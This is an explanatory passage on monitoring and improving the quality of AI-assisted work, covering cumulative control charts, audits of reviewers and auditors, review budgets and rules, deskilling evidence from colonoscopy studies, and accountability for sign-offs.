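A cumulative chart gets more information from the same weekly sample of 200 items by adding up small excesses from week to week. In this example, the manager subtracts 10 from each week's number of defective items and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. Ten is halfway between the 8 defective items expected at a 4% rate and the 12 expected at 6%. The chart signals an alarm when the total reaches 10.

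| Week | Items with a defect | Difference from 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | +4 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | +2 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | +5 | 13 (alarm) |

No single week came close to Shewhart's limit of 17. On average, the cumulative chart detects a rise to 6% in about five weeks instead of eleven, and it gives slightly fewer false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, reports a similar advantage for measurements such as the diameter of a hole. When the average shifts by one standard deviation, the ordinary chart takes about 44 measurements to detect it and the cumulative chart about 10. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so it makes sense to keep both. The chapter also describes starting the running total at half the alarm level in the weeks after a repair, so that the alarm comes sooner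 if the repair didn't work.

Both charts depend on a good estimate of the baseline. After four weeks of 200 items, the estimate could easily be wrong by 1.4 percentage points in either direction, and after 25 weeks by about half a point. If the estimate is too low, the manager will get frequent false alarms and may start to fix problems that don't exist. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming called this "tampering", and according to the chapter, it makes results more variable. A manager who rewrites the prompt after every bad week could easily make the briefs less consistent.

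### Finding out what changed

An alarm doesn't show whether the AI system or the reviewers got worse. To find out, the team needs to save copies of some drafts before review and audit those too.

| | Drafts with a defect | Share that reviewers catch | Finished work with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| The AI system gets worse | 30% | 80% | 6% |
| Reviewers get less careful | 20% | 70% | 6% |

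A manager who saw only the last column might buy a better model even though the reviewers needed more time. The manager can also add known errors to the output and count how many the reviewers catch.

The auditors' standard may also have changed. To test this, the team keeps a fixed set of old items with their sources and mixes them unlabelled into the auditors' work every few months. Since the items haven't changed, any difference in their grades comes from how the auditors graded them.

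Suppose the set has 300 items, of which the auditors originally passed 250 and failed 50. Six months later, they fail 5 of the 250 they once passed, or 2%. Most new work is also work they would once have passed, so the stricter standard alone would raise the measured defect rate from 4% to about 5.9%. The manager would see a decline even though the quality of the work had not changed. Five items are too few to correct the rate precisely, so someone should look at them to find out why the auditors changed their minds. They may have started to notice a kind of defect that they used to miss.

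It is more dangerous for auditors to become more lenient than to become stricter. If they now pass 10 of the 50 items they once failed, they are missing a fifth of the defects they used to find. A real rise in the defect rate from 4% to 5% would still appear as 4%.

### Fixing the process

A control chart with no alarms shows that the work is stable, but a stable error rate of 4% may still be far too high. A manager can lower it by reviewing harder or by changing the process that produces the errors. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), Deming argued for changing the process. He said companies should stop depending on inspection for quality because it comes after the defect is made, so the company pays to make defects, find them and correct them, day after day.

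Suppose half the defects found in audits of the briefs are revenue figures taken from the six-month column. Reviewers could look for this error every time, or the company could have software copy revenue from the machine-readable filings, so that the AI system never has to choose a column. One respondent in Rahman and colleagues' survey of code reviewers described a similar habit, in which the team added a point to the AI system's instruction file whenever a review comment led to a meaningful change in the code.

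Deming argued against relying on inspection, but made an exception for work in which mistakes are inevitable but intolerable, such as calculations in banks and insurance companies. AI output for clients often fits this description, since no one can yet eliminate a language model's errors. His argument is therefore a reason to use what reviewers find, but not to stop reviewing.

### Time and rules for review

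A plan for more output should include the hours to review it. If a team writes 100 briefs a week and each needs a 12-minute check, reviewers need 20 free hours. If they have only 10, the manager can find more reviewers, accept fewer briefs or choose which ones go out unchecked. Otherwise the reviewers will have to choose which ones to skip. Tate and Yang say that the person who created a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has roughly reversed this. They recommend budgeting time for review, though their advice is based partly on a panel discussion. At the company He and colleagues studied, review thinned out when output outgrew it, but nobody there tested whether budgeting time would have helped.

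Managers should also set the rules for skipping review before there is a deadline. Reviewers already treat some work as safer than other work. Rahman and colleagues asked them how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed the automatic tests.

| Kind of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
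| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap was largest for changes that are supposed to alter nothing, perhaps because automatic tests may not reveal an accidental alteration. An office equivalent is asking AI to shorten a brief that someone has already checked. The survey may overstate the gaps because the questions about AI came second and were worded slightly differently. It suggests that reviewers want risk-based rules, but it doesn't show that such rules prevent errors. Work that skips review should stay in the weekly audit so that the manager can restore the review if too many defects appear.

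Limits on size have similar support. In the same survey, 51% said they were more likely to put off or skip reviewing a very large AI-written change that nobody had divided into parts. Some wanted a cap on how many AI-written changes one contributor could have open at once. Tate and Yang point out that someone can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes that takes a reviewer hours to check. A manager could require people to submit such a report one section at a time, or ask whether the client needs 50 pages. These are stated practices and advice, and the survey did not measure whether reviewers find more defects in smaller pieces.

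The practice of making people show that they have checked their work is better documented. Two thirds of the reviewers in the survey wanted an AI-written change to pass its tests before they looked at it, and 57% wanted a clear description. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required people to disclose their use of AI. Another study cited by Rahman and colleagues found richer review discussions in projects with explicit policies, but those projects may have been more careful to begin with.

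Evidence that someone checked the work has to be hard to produce without doing the check. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about control rooms and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) noted that managers often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An AI system can also fill in a checklist. So even if the submitter notes the source of each figure, the reviewer should open two or three of the cited filings at random.

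Only indirect evidence supports crediting reviewers for the errors they catch. In experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people followed faulty AI less often when they were paid for correct answers, but neither team rewarded reviewers for finding errors. Rewarding every error might also encourage trivial objections. It would be safer to credit only errors that an independent auditor considers worth correcting, and to count review hours as productive work even when the reviewer finds nothing.

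### Losing the ability to check

All these measures depend on somebody still being able to recognise a defect. Bainbridge's main argument was that automation undermines this ability. It leaves people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails, but removes the daily work through which they learned how. Manual skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. She worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice.

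Her argument doesn't apply equally to all reviewers. An analyst checking a brief still practises reading filings if they open the filings instead of reading only the draft.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in procedures without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the system was introduced and 22.4% of the time after. The researchers compared 795 procedures from the three months before with 648 from the three months after.

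*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections to this study. Patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

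A newer trial found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI system. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
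|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. But the range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. Most of the doctors used the AI system for only about 100 procedures, and years of daily use might have a different effect.

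Evidence from other work is mixed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of several studies in which people did better with AI, but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access to it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with access to AI were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used it passively. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study, some junior recruiters feared they could no longer do parts of their job without AI, but other recruiters had used it to learn new skills.

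Practising with AI can also improve a skill. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practised without it, but improved more on a test the next day. They also improved more than people who received feedback from human editors. A test after one day can't show what happens over a career, but the result is good evidence that using AI doesn't always weaken a skill. People may learn from good examples if they pay attention to them.

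### Where future reviewers will come from

Beginners may never acquire the skills that experienced reviewers can lose. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts and reviewed the output critically, while novices more often copied it or looked at it superficially. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished, so a company that rewards only completed work may discourage the habits that produce good reviewers.

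*The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains how this could happen even if everyone acts sensibly. When AI is usually right, accepting any one answer is reasonable, but a junior who always does so gets no practice at judging. The paper also describes an experiment in which people suspended judgment 35% of the time without AI and only 1% when AI advice appeared automatically. Paying participants for accuracy made them more cautious, which suggests they still had the ability but lacked the motivation. However, the advice was almost always wrong, so the experiment is a poor guide to work with a reliable system.

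Beginners may also get less teaching. When Rahman and colleagues asked how communication changes with AI-written code, 28% of those who gave a substantive answer said their reviews become more direct and less like mentoring. Tate and Yang worry that companies are dismissing juniors or not hiring them, which leaves it unclear who will replace today's experts.

US job figures give this worry limited support. According to *The Capability Transfer*, employers attributed 116,175 announced job cuts to AI in the first seven months of 2026, and AI was the leading reason for five months in a row. But total announced cuts were 41% lower than in 2025, and announced hiring was 37% higher. These totals don't show what happened to junior jobs.

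*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, recommends restoring the practice that AI displaced, and Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An analyst could write one brief a month without AI, and a junior could check a draft alone before seeing a senior colleague's corrections. Nobody has established how much practice is enough. The unaided briefs would also provide the non-AI work needed for comparison in the audit.

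### Who answers for a nominal sign-off

The person who signs usually answers for a missed error, even if they had no real chance to find it. The Kansas court held lawyers responsible for briefs they had signed without checking. Many software projects similarly let contributors use AI but require them to understand, test and maintain the result. Tate and Yang note that an AI system can't be held accountable, because the law treats it as property, not a person. Responsibility to the client most often falls on the organisation that uses the system, or sometimes on the system's supplier if the tool was faulty.

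Professional rules can also hold managers responsible. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, a law firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules. A supervisor who knows about a violation in time to prevent the harm and does nothing is also responsible for it. The association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, adds that managers should set clear policies on generative AI, and that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A partner who gives a junior lawyer 200 AI-written pages to approve in an hour may therefore be held responsible for the result.

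The public may judge the individual more harshly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. Recent experimental evidence is only indirect. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) tested how people judge an expert whose mistake an AI assistant helps to correct. Visible mistakes counted against performance in much the same way across fields, while the effect of how the AI system stepped in was less consistent. But the experiment measured trust, not blame, and the AI system caught the person's error. People might judge a reviewer who missed an AI system's error more leniently, or more harshly because catching it was the reviewer's only job.

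A company can make a sign-off less of a formality by having it state what the signer did, such as "I compared all nine figures with the June filings". The signer also needs enough time for the check and the authority to refuse to sign. If the manager decides to send the brief unchecked, the record should carry the manager's name instead.
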